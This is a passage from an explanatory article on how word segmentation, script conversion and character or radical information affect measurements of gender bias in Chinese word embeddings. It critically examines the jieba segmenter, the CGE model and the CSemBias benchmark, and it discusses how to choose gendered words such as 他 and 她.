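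This seems to have happened in the nine-language study, judging by the word counts that Matthews and colleagues published. Their Chinese test words are in simplified characters, and they don't describe converting the corpus. 妻子 (wife) and 丈夫 (husband) are written the same way in both scripts, and 丈夫 appears 0.50 times as often as 妻子, almost the same as the English ratio of 0.48. 儿子 (son) and 父亲 (father) have different traditional forms, 兒子 and 父親. In English Wikipedia, "son" appears 1.54 times as often as "wife" and "father" 1.45 times as often, but the Chinese ratios are only 0.62 and 0.84. This is what one would expect if the traditional spellings went uncounted, but it isn't proof, because Chinese has other words for both relatives, including the single characters 子 and 父.

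Converting the whole corpus to one script removes most of the problem, but not all of it, because the scripts don't match one to one. Simplified 后 stands for both traditional 后 (queen or empress) and 後 (after), so conversion to simplified script merges a female word with a very common neutral one. Conversion also doesn't merge different regional words for the same thing, such as 程序员 in Beijing and 程式設計師 in Taipei, which both mean programmer.

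### How jieba divides a sentence

The usual program for word segmentation, or dividing Chinese text into words, is jieba. Jiao and Luo used it, as did Chen, Li and colleagues. The jieba documentation distributed with the Debian operating system describes three steps.

The first step is dictionary lookup. Jieba has a dictionary that gives a frequency for every word. It finds all the dictionary words that a sentence could contain and links them into a graph. Each path through the graph, from the first character to the last, is one possible division. One of the test sentences in the documentation, 乒乓球拍卖完了, has two sensible ones:

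- 乒乓球拍 / 卖 / 完 / 了 ("The table-tennis bats have sold out")
- 乒乓球 / 拍卖 / 完 / 了 ("The table-tennis balls have all been auctioned")

The characters are identical. The character 拍 is either the end of "table-tennis bat" or the beginning of "auction".

In the second step, jieba chooses the most probable path. It treats the probability of a division as the product of the probabilities of its words:

P(division) = P(word 1) × P(word 2) × … × P(last word),

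where the probability of a word is its share of all the counts in the dictionary. Since both divisions end in 完 / 了, only the first two words matter. Suppose that, per million words, the dictionary has 1 乒乓球拍 (bat), 200 卖 (sell), 10 乒乓球 (ball) and 30 拍卖 (auction). These numbers are invented. The products are 1 × 200 = 200 for the bats and 10 × 30 = 300 for the balls, so jieba would choose the auction, although most readers would probably think of a shop that has run out of bats. The method uses only the frequency of each word and ignores whether the words make sense together.

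In the third step, jieba uses a hidden Markov model to find words that aren't in its dictionary. This statistical model labels each leftover character as the beginning, middle or end of a word, or as a word by itself. It picks the most probable series of labels, based on how often each character occurs in each position and which labels tend to follow each other. For example, it finds the name 杭研 in the sentence 他来到了网易杭研大厦 ("He came to the NetEase Hangyan building"). The model can also produce words that don't exist, and the documentation recommends switching it off if that happens.

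*jieba3*, a rewrite of jieba available on the Python Package Index, still uses these three steps and divides text into the same words as jieba when the settings are equivalent.

Even a perfect program would have to follow one of several standards, because linguists disagree about what counts as a Chinese word. Meng, Li and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* In the sentence "Yao Ming reaches the final", one widely used hand-divided collection keeps the basketball player's name, 姚明, as a single word. Another separates the surname 姚 from the given name 明, which is also an ordinary character meaning "bright". Under the second standard, the full Chinese names in a WEAT list would have no vectors.

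### The case of 女医生 (woman doctor)

The same uncertainty affects words at the centre of a gender test. A woman doctor is a 女医生, from 女 (woman) and 医生 (doctor). By jieba's rule, this stays in one piece only if the dictionary lists it and if

P(女医生) > P(女) × P(医生).

The documentation uses this inequality to explain why jieba tends to split 台中 (Taichung, a city in Taiwan) into 台 and 中. Suppose the counts in the dictionary add up to 10 million, with 20,000 for 女 and 10,000 for 医生. The product of the two probabilities is 0.002 × 0.001, which corresponds to a count of 20. Jieba keeps 女医生 whole if its count is above 20, and otherwise splits it.

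Both outcomes can distort the score of 医生. Suppose a corpus mentions doctors 1,000 times, with 600 mentions of men and 400 of women. Writers rarely point out that a doctor is male, so 590 of the mentions of men use 医生 and only 10 use 男医生 (male doctor). Of the mentions of women, 200 use 医生 and 200 use 女医生. Suppose also that each mention has one pronoun nearby, 他 (he) or 她 (she). The table shows which gendered words would appear near 医生 in training.

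| Treatment | Uses of 医生 | 她 nearby | 他 nearby | 女 next to it | 男 next to it | Female share of gendered neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds kept whole | 790 | 200 | 590 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Compounds split | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 10 | 50% |

Women account for 400 of the 1,000 mentions, so the correct share is 40%. If the compounds stay whole, half of the mentions of women don't count toward the vector for 医生 ("doctor"), because 女医生 ("woman doctor") is a separate word with its own vector. This makes "doctor" seem more male than it is in the text. If jieba splits the compounds, all the mentions of women count, but many count twice, once through the pronoun and once through 女 ("female"). Training then moves the vector for 医生 closer to the one for 女, and there are too few cases of 男 ("male") to offset this, so "doctor" seems more female than it is.

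This argument is inferred from how word2vec works, and the size of the effect in a real corpus is unknown. A direct test would be to train on the same text twice, once with the compounds whole and once with them split, and compare the scores. Jiao and Luo divided their text in only one way, as did Chen, Li and colleagues. There is some evidence for half of the argument from a different task, in which Meng and colleagues had a program judge whether two questions about loans meant the same. Jieba had kept 利息费用 (interest expense) as one word in the first question, and the program failed to connect it with 利息 (interest) in the second. Similarly, a program that receives 女医生 as one unit has no information that it contains 医生.

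The distortion may also vary between occupations in the same test. Jieba's rule keeps a compound whole when it appears more often than chance would predict. If writers often specify that a doctor is a woman but rarely do so for a driver, 女医生 ("woman doctor") may stay whole while the compound for a woman driver gets split. The score for "doctor" would then be too male and the score for "driver" too female, and the segmenter would account for part of the difference.

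Comparisons with English have a similar problem. English writes "female doctor" with a space, so standard training always treats it as two words. If a Chinese embedding keeps 女医生 whole, its word for "doctor" could be more strongly associated with men than the English word is, even if the two corpora described doctors in the same way.

### Counting the test words first

Researchers can easily find many preparation errors by counting every test word in the divided text before calculating any score. Chen, Mahoney and colleagues did this for all nine languages and found several problems unrelated to bias.

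The researchers' first German count was zero for every word. German nouns begin with a capital letter, but the software had put the whole corpus in lower case, so a search for "Frau" (woman) found nothing. This was simple to fix, but lower case also merges words that German spelling keeps apart, such as "Junge" (boy) and "junge" (young). "Junge" ended up with a female score, and the researchers suspect that this merger is part of the reason.

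In Arabic, the counts for "filmmaker", "astronaut" and "astronomer" were zero because Arabic expresses them as phrases. The program divided the text at spaces, so no phrase could have a vector. In Wolof, only two of the 32 occupation words appeared, "nit" (person) 1,401 times and "waykat" (musician) five times, which is too little data for a meaningful gender score. Chen, Mahoney and colleagues attribute the missing words mainly to the small size of the corpus, though phrases and inconsistent spelling also contributed.

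An unexpectedly high count can reveal a problem, as a zero can. In the tables of Matthews and colleagues, the Arabic word for "son", ولد, occurs 263,029 times, 23 times as often as the word for "daughter". Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so the same letters also spell "was born", which is common in biographies. The word for a female teacher, مدرسة, occurs 43,592 times and the male form only 2,771 times, probably because مدرسة also means "school". Spanish "música" can mean a female musician but nearly always means "music", and it is seven times as frequent as "músico". The vectors for these three words therefore mostly reflect the meanings "was born", "school" and "music".

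Low counts are harder to interpret. Chinese Wikipedia has only 78 uses of 分析员, the translation chosen for "analyst", against 26,908 uses of "analyst" in the English edition. The translation may be unusual, since many people would say 分析师. Jieba or a similar program may have split the word into 分析 (analyse) and 员 (a suffix for people), or the missing cases may be in traditional script. Searching the undivided text would help separate these explanations. If the three characters occur together far more than 78 times, the program has been splitting the word. If the traditional spelling is common, the count missed those uses because of their script.

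Very rare words usually get no vector. Chen, Li and colleagues ignored words that occurred fewer than five times, and Jiao and Luo set the minimum at eight. Such limits can remove much of a vocabulary. Meng and colleagues used jieba to divide a collection of about 615,000 words and found that 48.7% of its distinct words occurred only once and 77.4% no more than four times. A minimum of five would delete that 77.4%, although those words make up only 10.1% of the text. The share deleted should be smaller in a corpus of hundreds of millions of words, but the word for an uncommon occupation can still be lost.

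Missing words are a particular problem when researchers compare two corpora, because they can only use words that occur in both. Yang and Roberts had to drop six target words from their comparison of the two encyclopedias. Dropping them is reasonable for the calculation, but a word's absence may itself reflect a difference in what people can write. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a Baidu Baike page on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error. If researchers list the words they dropped, readers can judge whether the losses matter.

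### Repairing the division

The most direct remedy is to add the test words to the segmenter's dictionary. Chen, Li and colleagues did this for every word in their test so that jieba would recognise them. This prevents most zero counts, but jieba may then join characters that don't form a word in that sentence. Its documentation gives the example 如果放到post中将出错 ("If you put it in the post, there will be an error"), where 中 means "in" and 将 means "will", but jieba joins them into 中将 ("lieutenant general"). If 中将 were on a list of occupations, its vector would partly reflect sentences like this one. Adding 医生 ("doctor") to the dictionary also doesn't settle whether 女医生 ("female doctor") should be one word or two. The researcher has to make a rule for such compounds and apply it to men and women alike.

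Another option is to try a second segmenter. *An Evaluation Dataset for Legal Word Embedding (2022)* started with jieba and switched to CKIPTagger, a program from Taiwan's Academia Sinica, after a manual review of the results. Jieba did worse on traditional characters and worse still on legal terms. Its documentation offers a larger dictionary for traditional text, which may narrow the gap. The comparison matters for work on Chinese Wikipedia, much of which comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

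Other results suggest that the choice of segmenter makes little difference to performance on general language tasks. Meng and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of their experiments with two other segmenters. *MarkBERT (2022)* presents a later Chinese language model that reads characters, with extra markers between words. The markers improved its results, but a finer division of the text worked about as well as the original one. Two segmenters can be equally useful for such tasks and still treat 女医生 differently, just as the two encyclopedias produced equally accurate classifiers that made different errors.

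A more radical option is to skip segmentation and train on single characters. Meng and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tasks and found that character models nearly always did better. On two tests of whether sentences match in meaning, character models scored 84.4% and 82.2%, against 83.1% and 79.3% for word models. In English-to-Chinese translation, character models scored about three points higher on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations on a 100-point scale. Word models did better on only one of five text-classification datasets, by 0.05 points.

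Their main explanation is that words are too rare to learn well. They trained a program on restaurant reviews and tested it on product reviews. With words as units, 11.79% of the test sentences contained a unit that wasn't in the training reviews, but with characters only 0.56% did. When they removed sentences with unknown words, the advantage of characters shrank, which supports the explanation.

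Later results are more mixed. In *Short Text Classification via Term Graph (2020)*, dividing two sets of short texts into words with jieba raised the accuracy of most methods. One method's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.1% on the first set, while fastText's fell from 92.7% to 91.0%. The success of *MarkBERT* also suggests that word boundaries carry useful information, even for a model that reads characters.

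Single characters have a more basic drawback for a bias test. The test needs a score for "doctor" (医生), but characters alone provide only 医 (medicine) and 生. The character 生 also means "student", "raw" and "to give birth", and the last meaning could easily make it lean female. Adding character information to word vectors, rather than replacing words with characters, still requires segmentation.

Some methods compromise between words and characters. One uses subword units, which are frequent character sequences that a program learns from the text. In the English-to-Chinese translation test, they did better than words but slightly worse than characters. *Improving Chinese Segmentation-free Word Embedding With Unsupervised Association Measure (2020)* uses no segmenter and instead selects character sequences by how strongly their characters are associated. Its vocabulary can contain both 医生 and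 女医生, so uses of 女医生 can also count as evidence about 医生, although the adjacent 女 could still have too much influence.

### Word boundaries in other languages

Japanese and Thai are also written without spaces between words. The Thai term for a woman doctor, แพทย์หญิง, consists of "doctor" followed by "woman", so a segmenter can keep it whole or split it, as in Chinese. The Japanese term, 女医, combines "woman" with only the first character of 医者, the ordinary word for a doctor. Splitting 女医 would not produce 医者, so the vector for 医者 leaves out these mentions of women doctors however the text is segmented.

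Turkish puts spaces between words, but a word can have many suffixes. From "doktor" come "doktorlar" (doctors), "doktorlarımız" (our doctors) and "doktorlarımızdan" (from our doctors). A program that divides text at spaces gives each form its own vector, which spreads the evidence about doctors over many rarer words. Finnish has the same problem, with forms such as "lääkäreillemme" (to our doctors). Lemmatization replaces each form with its dictionary form, so that they all share one vector. This removes almost nothing that a Turkish gender test needs, because Turkish suffixes hardly ever mark gender. In Spanish, however, it could turn "enfermera" (female nurse) into "enfermero" (male nurse), and the text would no longer show that the nurse is a woman.

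## Using characters and radicals in training

Word2vec has no information about the parts of a Chinese word, regardless of how the text is segmented. A Chinese reader can see that 妈妈 (mum) and 姐姐 (elder sister) both contain the component 女, which means "woman". Several groups have added this kind of information to training, and one has argued that doing so reduces gender bias.

### What the parts of a word mean

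Most Chinese words have two or more characters, which usually contribute to the word's meaning. Jiao and Luo give the example of 娴静 (demure). 静 means "quiet". 娴 means "refined", but people mostly use it to describe women, so the word takes its gender association from its first character.

More than 80% of Chinese characters combine a radical that hints at the meaning with a component that hints at the sound, according to *Teaching Semantic Radicals Facilitates Inferring New Character Meaning in Sentence Reading*. In 妈 (mum, pronounced mā), 女 (woman) hints at the meaning and 马 (horse, mǎ) at the sound. 女 is also the radical of 姐 (elder sister) and 她 (she). Chinese has no feminine endings, and *Gender representation in Chinese language* (2020) describes this radical as a direct sign of femininity.

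A radical is not always a reliable hint to a character's meaning. 樹 (tree) and 權 (power) share the radical for wood, as *Hong Kong Chinese character psycholinguistic norms* notes, but power has nothing to do with wood. Likewise, 女 (woman) is the radical of the very common characters 好 (good), 如 (as, if) and 始 (begin). It also appears in 婪 (greedy) and 奸 (wicked), so a sentence calling a man greedy and wicked can contain the radical for woman twice. *Masculine Hegemony and Resistance in Chinese Language* (2019) argues that such characters imply disrespect for women.

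Unpleasant characters do not seem to be typical of those with the "woman" radical, however. Cherng, Chang and Chen (2009), in *A new look at gender inequality in Chinese*, had 43 students in Taiwan rate 323 characters as positive, neutral or negative. The average rating of the 103 characters with the radical was positive. The students did not rate how male or female the characters seemed, so the study doesn't show how much gender the radical conveys.

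### Adding characters

The character-enhanced word embedding model (CWE), which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Joint Learning of Character and Word Embeddings*, learns a vector for every character as well as every word. It changes CBOW in one place. Where CBOW uses the vector of a neighbouring word, CWE uses half the word's own vector plus half the average of its characters' vectors:

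x = ½ × (w + (1/N) × Σ c(k)).

Here w is the word's own vector, N is the number of characters in the word, and c(k) is the vector of its k-th character.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and a positive first number means a female lean. With invented values, the calculation for 娴静 is:

- The word's own vector is (0.10, 0.90).
- The character vectors are (0.70, 0.50) for 娴 and (0.10, 0.70) for 静, with an average of (0.40, 0.60).
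- The combined vector is ½ × (0.50, 1.50) = (0.25, 0.75).

The characters have raised the female lean from 0.10 to 0.25. When the program corrects its prediction, it adjusts the character vectors along with the word vector. The vector for 娴 therefore draws on every word that contains the character, which helps if 娴静 itself is rare.

The same sharing can give a word a gender lean that its use doesn't justify. 娴熟 means "skilled" and can describe a surgeon of either sex. Suppose its own vector is neutral, at (0, 0.90), and the vector for 熟 is (0, 0.80). The vectors for the two characters average (0.35, 0.65), so the combined vector is (0.175, 0.775), which leans female because 娴 also appears in the word for "demure".

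*Learning Chinese Word Representations From Glyphs Of Characters* (2017) points out that some words don't get their meaning from their characters at all. 沙发 (sofa) borrows the sound of the English word, and its first character means "sand". Chen, Xu and colleagues recognise this problem and that some characters have several meanings, but the basic formula above doesn't deal with either problem.

Jiao and Luo trained CBOW and CWE on the same news text and tested both with analogies. CWE answered 19.7% of the questions about word formation correctly, against 11.1% for CBOW. On questions about meaning, it did only slightly better (24.6% against 23.5%). Its gender scores agreed with human ratings about as well as CBOW's.

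### Adding radicals

Chen, Li and colleagues used radicals in place of characters and called the result the Chinese Gender-neutral word Embedding model (CGE). They reason that radicals show which words are male or female by definition, and that a model with this information can detect when a gender association is only a stereotype. They took the radicals of 20,879 characters from a dictionary website, 218 different radicals in all, and trained the model on their one-gigabyte Wikipedia corpus. They describe CGE as unsupervised because it needs no lists of male and female words.

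The model has two versions, and the radical-added one uses the CWE formula with radical vectors instead of character vectors. The vector for 她 (she) becomes half its own vector and half the vector for its radical, 女. The vector for 律师 (lawyer) becomes half its own vector and half the average of the vectors for 彳 and 巾, the radicals of its two characters.

The radical-enhanced version keeps words and radicals apart. The program averages the neighbouring words into one vector and their radicals into another, then uses each average separately to predict the hidden word. Training maximises the sum

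log p(word | neighbouring words) + log p(word | neighbouring radicals),

averaged over the corpus. A word's vector never includes a radical's vector, but it moves towards the radicals that often occur around the word.

Neither version of CGE includes a step that removes stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing subtracts the gender component from neutral words, and the GloVe variant GN-GloVe confines gender to a few of the numbers in each vector. CGE does nothing to move 护士 (nurse) away from 她. Training could even bring them closer, because each time 她 occurs near 护士, the vector for 护士 moves towards an average that includes 女.

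### The CSemBias test

To test CGE, Chen, Li and colleagues had three native speakers translate SemBias, an English test also used by Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*. Each item of the Chinese version, CSemBias, has four pairs of words:

- a definitional pair, such as 神父–修女 (priest–nun)
- a stereotype pair, such as 医生–护士 (doctor–nurse)
- two unrelated pairs, such as 狗–猫 (dog–cat) and 书–杂志 (book–magazine).

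The program subtracts the second word of each pair from the first and compares the result with 他 minus 她 (he minus she). It chooses the pair with the highest cosine similarity. With a perfect embedding, it would always choose the definitional pair. Combining 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotype pairs gives 440 items. Some English pairs had no Chinese equivalent, so the translators substituted others, such as 弟弟–妹妹 (younger brother–younger sister) for headmaster–headmistress.

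The competing debiasing methods need lists of gendered words, and Chen, Li and colleagues put 20 of the 22 definitional pairs into those lists. Matching each of the other two pairs with each of the 20 stereotype pairs gives a held-out subset of 40 items. The table shows how often each embedding chose the definitional pair. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Embedding | All 440 items | The 400 items with listed pairs | The 40 held-out items |
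|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 49.1% | 50% | 40.0% |
| word2vec | 72.5% | 75% | 47.5% |
| GloVe with hard debiasing | 73.6% | 79% | 17.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 92.5% | 100% | 17.5% |
| CGE, radical-enhanced | 86.8% | 88% | 75.0% |
| CGE, radical-added | 93.4% | 94.5% | 82.5% |

On the full test, the radical-added version is less than one percentage point ahead of GN-GloVe. But GN-GloVe got every item right when the definitional pair was on its list and only 7 of 40 right when it wasn't. The radical-added version got 33 of those 40 right without any list. If the result holds for other pairs, this is an advantage for a language with few ready-made word lists.

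Radicals don't always help. MGE, an earlier embedding that combines words, characters and radicals, chose the definitional pair in 63.6% of all items and CWE in 57.3%, both worse than plain word2vec. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that the other information in such models makes the gender radicals less important.

### How much the held-out result can show

The subset's 40 items test only two definitional pairs, each against the same 20 stereotype pairs. Each pair of words has the same cosine with 他 minus 她 in every item where it appears. The score would be the reported 33 out of 40 if one definitional pair scored highest in all 20 of its items and the other in 13. A different second pair could then move the score anywhere between 50% and 100%. The paper's significance test treats the items as independent, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

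English results also suggest that such a small subset is unstable. Kaneko and Bollegala trained GloVe on Wikipedia from January 2017, as did Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*. Both teams report 57.5% on the English held-out subset before debiasing, but after hard debiasing Kaneko and Bollegala report 25% and Shin and colleagues report 50%. When Shin and colleagues applied hard debiasing in Korean, the score on the full test fell from 80.4% to 41.4%, while the score on the subset rose from 76.3% to 89.2%.

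The comparison with GN-GloVe also has problems. In English, GN-GloVe chose the definitional pair in 75% of the held-out items, according to Kaneko and Bollegala, so its 17.5% in Chinese may come from the translated word lists, the corpus or the choice of the two pairs rather than a general weakness of the method. GN-GloVe also builds on GloVe, which did much worse than word2vec on the Chinese corpus, while CGE builds on word2vec. Hard debiasing works on any finished embedding, so Chen, Li and colleagues could have applied it to word2vec for a fairer comparison, but they report it only for GloVe.

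### A radical on both sides of the comparison

A more serious problem is that CGE adds the vector for the radical 女 to 她, which defines the direction in the test, and to many of the female words that the model is supposed to recognise, such as 妹妹 (younger sister) and 修女 (nun). None of the four stereotype pairs given as examples in the paper contains the radical.

An invented example shows how adding radicals can change a score. Suppose the radical 女 has the vector (0, 0, −1) and all other radicals have zero vectors. The table shows the differences between word vectors before and after adding the radicals. It leaves out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the cosine.

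| Pair | Difference without radicals | Cosine with 他 − 她 | Difference with radicals | Cosine with 他 − 她 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 他 − 她 (he − she) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 弟弟 − 妹妹 (brother − sister) | (0.3, 0.9, 0) | 0.32 | (0.3, 0.9, 1) | 0.67 |
| 医生 − 护士 (doctor − nurse) | (0.5, 0.8, 0) | 0.53 | (0.5, 0.8, 0) | 0.37 |

The program chooses doctor–nurse without radicals, which counts as bias, and brother–sister with them, which counts as correct. The difference between "doctor" and "nurse" is the same in both cases. The program switches to the definitional pair because "she" and "sister" now share a component.

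This argument applies directly to the radical-added version, assuming the test used its combined vectors. The radical-enhanced version doesn't add radicals to word vectors, so any effect there is indirect, and its scores are lower. It is not known how much of the improvement comes from the shared radical. A model can score high on CSemBias because it recognises defining words better, even if it still has its stereotypes.

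Psychologists have controlled for this problem in experiments on readers. Su, Molinaro and colleagues (2016), in *When “He” Can Also Be “She”*, measured brain responses to pronouns that did or didn't match the person in a sentence. They used the names of well-known people instead of words such as 妈 and 姐, because most female-defining nouns have 女 in the same position as 她, and the shared radical could itself affect the response.

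Shared spelling can also distort embeddings in other languages. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, used Estonian vectors from fastText, a program that builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences. When they based a gender direction on "mehelik" (masculine) and "naiselik" (feminine), the unrelated word "ahelik" (chain) landed at the male end because it shares letters with "mehelik".

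CGE also treats 亻 as the male counterpart of 女. Chen, Li and colleagues say that this radical denotes people and includes male information. But it means "person", and Su and colleagues describe 他 as the default pronoun for anyone. 亻 also appears in 你 (you) and in the plural marker 们, so 她们 ("they", for a group of women) contains both 女 and 亻, as does 修女 (nun), a female word in the test. The male words 男 (male), 哥 (elder brother), 弟 (younger brother) and 爸 (dad) all have other radicals. CGE therefore gives many female words a common component without doing the same for male words.

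A fairer test would separate the definitional pairs by whether the female word contains 女. It does in 弟弟–妹妹 (younger brother–younger sister), but not in 父亲–母亲 (father–mother) or 先生–太太 (Mr–Mrs). If CGE improved as much on the pairs without 女 as on those with it, the shared radical could not be the main explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues don't report results separately for the two groups.

To find out whether stereotypes have weakened, researchers would also need the gender scores of words such as 护士 before and after the change. They would need to check the words' neighbours as well, since Gonen and Goldberg found that debiased English words still cluster by their old gender associations. CSemBias doesn't measure this remaining bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) describes a method, RAN-Debias, that tries to remove it by also changing which words lie close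 together.

Radicals also cause a problem for anyone who wants to measure bias rather than reduce it, because the score then mixes how people write today with how the writing system developed. In word2vec, 贪婪 (greedy) leans female only if writers use it in female contexts, but when radicals are added, it can also lean female because of a radical in a character that is many centuries old.

### What the radicals cost

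Debiasing can damage the other information in an embedding, so Chen, Li and colleagues also tested general quality. They first compared the embeddings' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings, and found only small differences between the models. On a set of 240 pairs, the rank correlation was 0.512 for radical-added CGE, 0.507 for radical-enhanced CGE and 0.501 for word2vec. On a second set, word2vec did slightly better, at 0.599 against 0.588 and 0.582.

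The analogy results are less reassuring. The test has 1,124 questions of the form "Rome is to Italy as Berlin is to what?".

| Questions | word2vec | CGE, radical-added | CGE, radical-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,124) | 79.5% | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| Capitals (677) | 84.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| States (175) | 88.6% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Family (272) | 60.3% | 49.6% | 55.5% |

Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that performance didn't degrade significantly. That is fair for the total, but radical-added CGE answered 29 fewer family questions correctly than word2vec. A better representation of "male" and "female" should help most with family words. One possible reason for the drop is that the male words have different radicals. The change from 爸爸 (dad) to 妈妈 (mum) replaces 父 with 女, while the change from 哥哥 (elder brother) to 姐姐 (elder sister) replaces 口 with 女. Adding radicals makes these two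 changes less similar, and analogies depend on that similarity.

The competing methods also did badly on family questions. Hard debiasing reduced GloVe's score from 49.3% to 30.9%, and GN-GloVe scored 38.2%. CGE's score fell less from that of the embedding it started with.

### Later work on gender in characters

Gender associations in Chinese embeddings go well beyond words with an obviously male or female character. Guilbeault and Desikan scored 23,961 two-character words with ready-made Chinese vectors and found that more masculine words tend to be more abstract, with a correlation of −0.111 between masculinity and concreteness. The correlation hardly changed, at −0.095, when they removed about 400 words that contained characters such as 女, 父 (father) or 她 or that defined the gender direction. One of the most masculine words in their results was 如何 (how), even though its first character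 has the radical 女.

Language models that read single characters offer another way to reduce bias. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained a model that gives each character 16 fixed vectors, called senses. The model predicts the next character from a weighted sum of the senses of the preceding characters. Context changes the weights but not the senses, so a researcher can reduce the influence of one sense wherever the character occurs.

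The word 士兵 (soldier) contains 兵 (arms), which Sun and Hewitt considered a source of male bias. They gave the model sentences about soldiers and compared the probabilities of 他 (he) and 她 (she) as the next character, dividing the larger by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Removing one sense from 兵 reduced the average ratio from 58.1 to 21.3. For 警察 (police), the same change to 警 reduced it from 23.6 to 9.5. Subtracting the gender direction from the characters in an ordinary model of similar size reduced the ratio only from 70.3 to 55.6 for soldiers and from 20.9 to 20.5 for police.

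This experiment measures the stereotype itself, which CSemBias doesn't, but it reports results for only four occupations. For 教师 (teacher), the ratio fell from 4.7 to 3.7, still higher than the untreated ordinary model's 2.5. Removing the sense from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one, which Sun and Hewitt found surprising. A ratio of 1 isn't necessarily the right target, because Chinese writers also use 他 for a person whose sex they don't know.

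Most language models process characters as indivisible units and can't directly access their radicals. Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024), in *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, asked models to list the main components of characters in order. GPT-4 named the first component correctly for 58% of characters but the second for only 6%. The models labelled parts of speech better when given the correct components, but the study didn't test whether the components changed the models' gender associations.

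## Choosing the words that stand for male and female

Once the vectors exist, a researcher has to choose the words that define "male" and "female". The lack of grammatical gender in Chinese doesn't make this harder than in English, because English nouns have none either. In this respect, Chinese is more like English than Spanish or German is. In their nine-language study, Chen, Mahoney and colleagues group English with Chinese, Farsi and Wolof and apply the 2016 method to all four directly.

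Chinese has no noun classes, which removes two problems. Adjectives don't change to match a noun, so the words around 水 (water) aren't marked for gender, unlike those around Spanish "agua". Occupation words also have a single form. 服务员 covers both "waiter" and "waitress", so researchers don't need to average the scores of masculine and feminine forms, as the nine-language study did for Spanish and German.

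Chinese still has many words whose meaning includes gender, such as kinship terms. It also has the characters 男 (male) and 女 (female), which writers can add to almost any word for a person, and the written pronouns 他 (he) and 她 (she). A researcher can build a gender direction from any of these, but each has different complications.

### 男 and 女 as markers

Writers use 男 (male) and 女 (female) unevenly. *Call me a woman or a PhD, why a woman PhD?* (Fan, 2024) gives an example from the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, which honoured ten women from history with statues. The French description of Jeanne Barret uses the feminine "exploratrice", the English one uses "explorer", and the Chinese one uses 女探险家 (female explorer). Yet the Chinese description of Louise Michel as a teacher and writer leaves out 女. Writers rarely add 男 when describing men. Fan cites a search of the *People's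 Daily* that found one use of 男教授 (male professor) and none of 男作家 (male writer).

Fan also asked 200 native speakers to rate sentences such as "Zhao's younger sister is a female pilot", where the marker is redundant because "sister" already gives the person's sex. They accepted a redundant 女 more readily than a redundant 男. Only their acceptance of 男 depended on the stereotype attached to the role.

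男 and 女 are probably a poor defining pair for a test of occupations, because when 女 is treated as a separate word, as in 女医生 (woman doctor), it pulls job titles towards the female end. Full nouns like 女人 (woman) and 男人 (man) should avoid most of this problem, since writers seldom attach them to job titles.

### 他 and 她

The written distinction between 他 ("he") and 她 ("she"), both pronounced tā, is about a century old. Before 1917, according to the historian Jortay, Chinese had no separate pronoun for "she", and 他 could refer to anyone. The linguist Liu Bannong proposed 她 after struggling to translate fiction full of pronouns. Textbooks and dictionaries spread it in the 1920s and 1930s, according to Zhao's (2012) review of Huang Xingtao's history of the character.

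Accounts differ on what then happened to 他. In Zhao's summary of Huang, its meaning narrowed to "he". Batson (2023) recounts in *How Chinese ruined a perfectly good gender-neutral pronoun* that nobody proposed a matching new character for men, which left 他 available for people in general. Each account describes part of current usage. Writers use 他 for a man, but also for a person whose sex they don't know, and they use the plural 他们 for mixed groups. Official style encouraged the general use. Jortay describes a 1952 manual, later the standard for editors across China, that banned forms such as "he or she".

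The general use of 他 may be weakening. Davey's *Ta for noticing* reports a survey of more than 100 queer Chinese speakers in 12 countries. Only one of the women and gender-diverse respondents used 他, and that person considered it neutral. But the survey was about the pronouns people choose for themselves, and a regulation can still use 他 for an unknown applicant.

In a gender direction built from 他 (he) and 她 (she), 她 is the more reliable end because it nearly always refers to a particular woman or girl. 他 is also used for people in general, so words such as "applicant" or "citizen", which occur in rules that apply to everyone, can falsely appear to lean male.

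The pair still works fairly well in practice. When Guilbeault and Desikan built a direction from 他 and 她 alone, the most female words were "elder sister", "mum", "aunt", "younger sister" and "girl". The most male words came from war and sport, such as 战术 (tactics) and 防守 (defend), and none were words for men. They also built a direction from ten pairs of nouns instead of pronouns, and 他们 (they) was the third most male of nearly 24,000 words. This suggests that 他们 still appears largely in contexts similar to those of male words, even though it is also used for mixed groups.

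Dutch pronouns worked much worse. "Zij" means both "she" and "they", so the female end of a direction built from "hij" (he) and "zij" contained words such as "wij" (we) and "gezamenlijk" (jointly).

The Chinese pair 他 (he) and 她 (she) can't be used for writing from before 1917, when 他 meant anyone. In transcripts of speech, the transcriber has to choose between the two characters because they sound the same. Some writers now use the Latin letters TA as an inclusive pronoun, but these are lost if a researcher deletes all non-Chinese characters, as Chen, Li and colleagues did.

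### Brothers, sisters and grandparents

Kinship words seem the safest choice because gender is part of their definition, but Chinese kinship terms can also specify relative age or side of the family. An elder brother is 哥哥 and a younger one is 弟弟, while an elder sister is 姐姐 and a younger one is 妹妹. "Sister–brother" therefore has four possible translations, and only two of them pair elder with elder or younger with younger. A father's parents are 爷爷 and 奶奶, and a mother's parents are 外公 and 外婆.

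An invented example shows why the match matters. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for gender (positive is female) and the second for age (positive is older):

- 姐姐 (elder sister) = (1, 1) and 妹妹 (younger sister) = (1, −1)
- 哥哥 (elder brother) = (−1, 1) and 弟弟 (younger brother) = (−1, −1).

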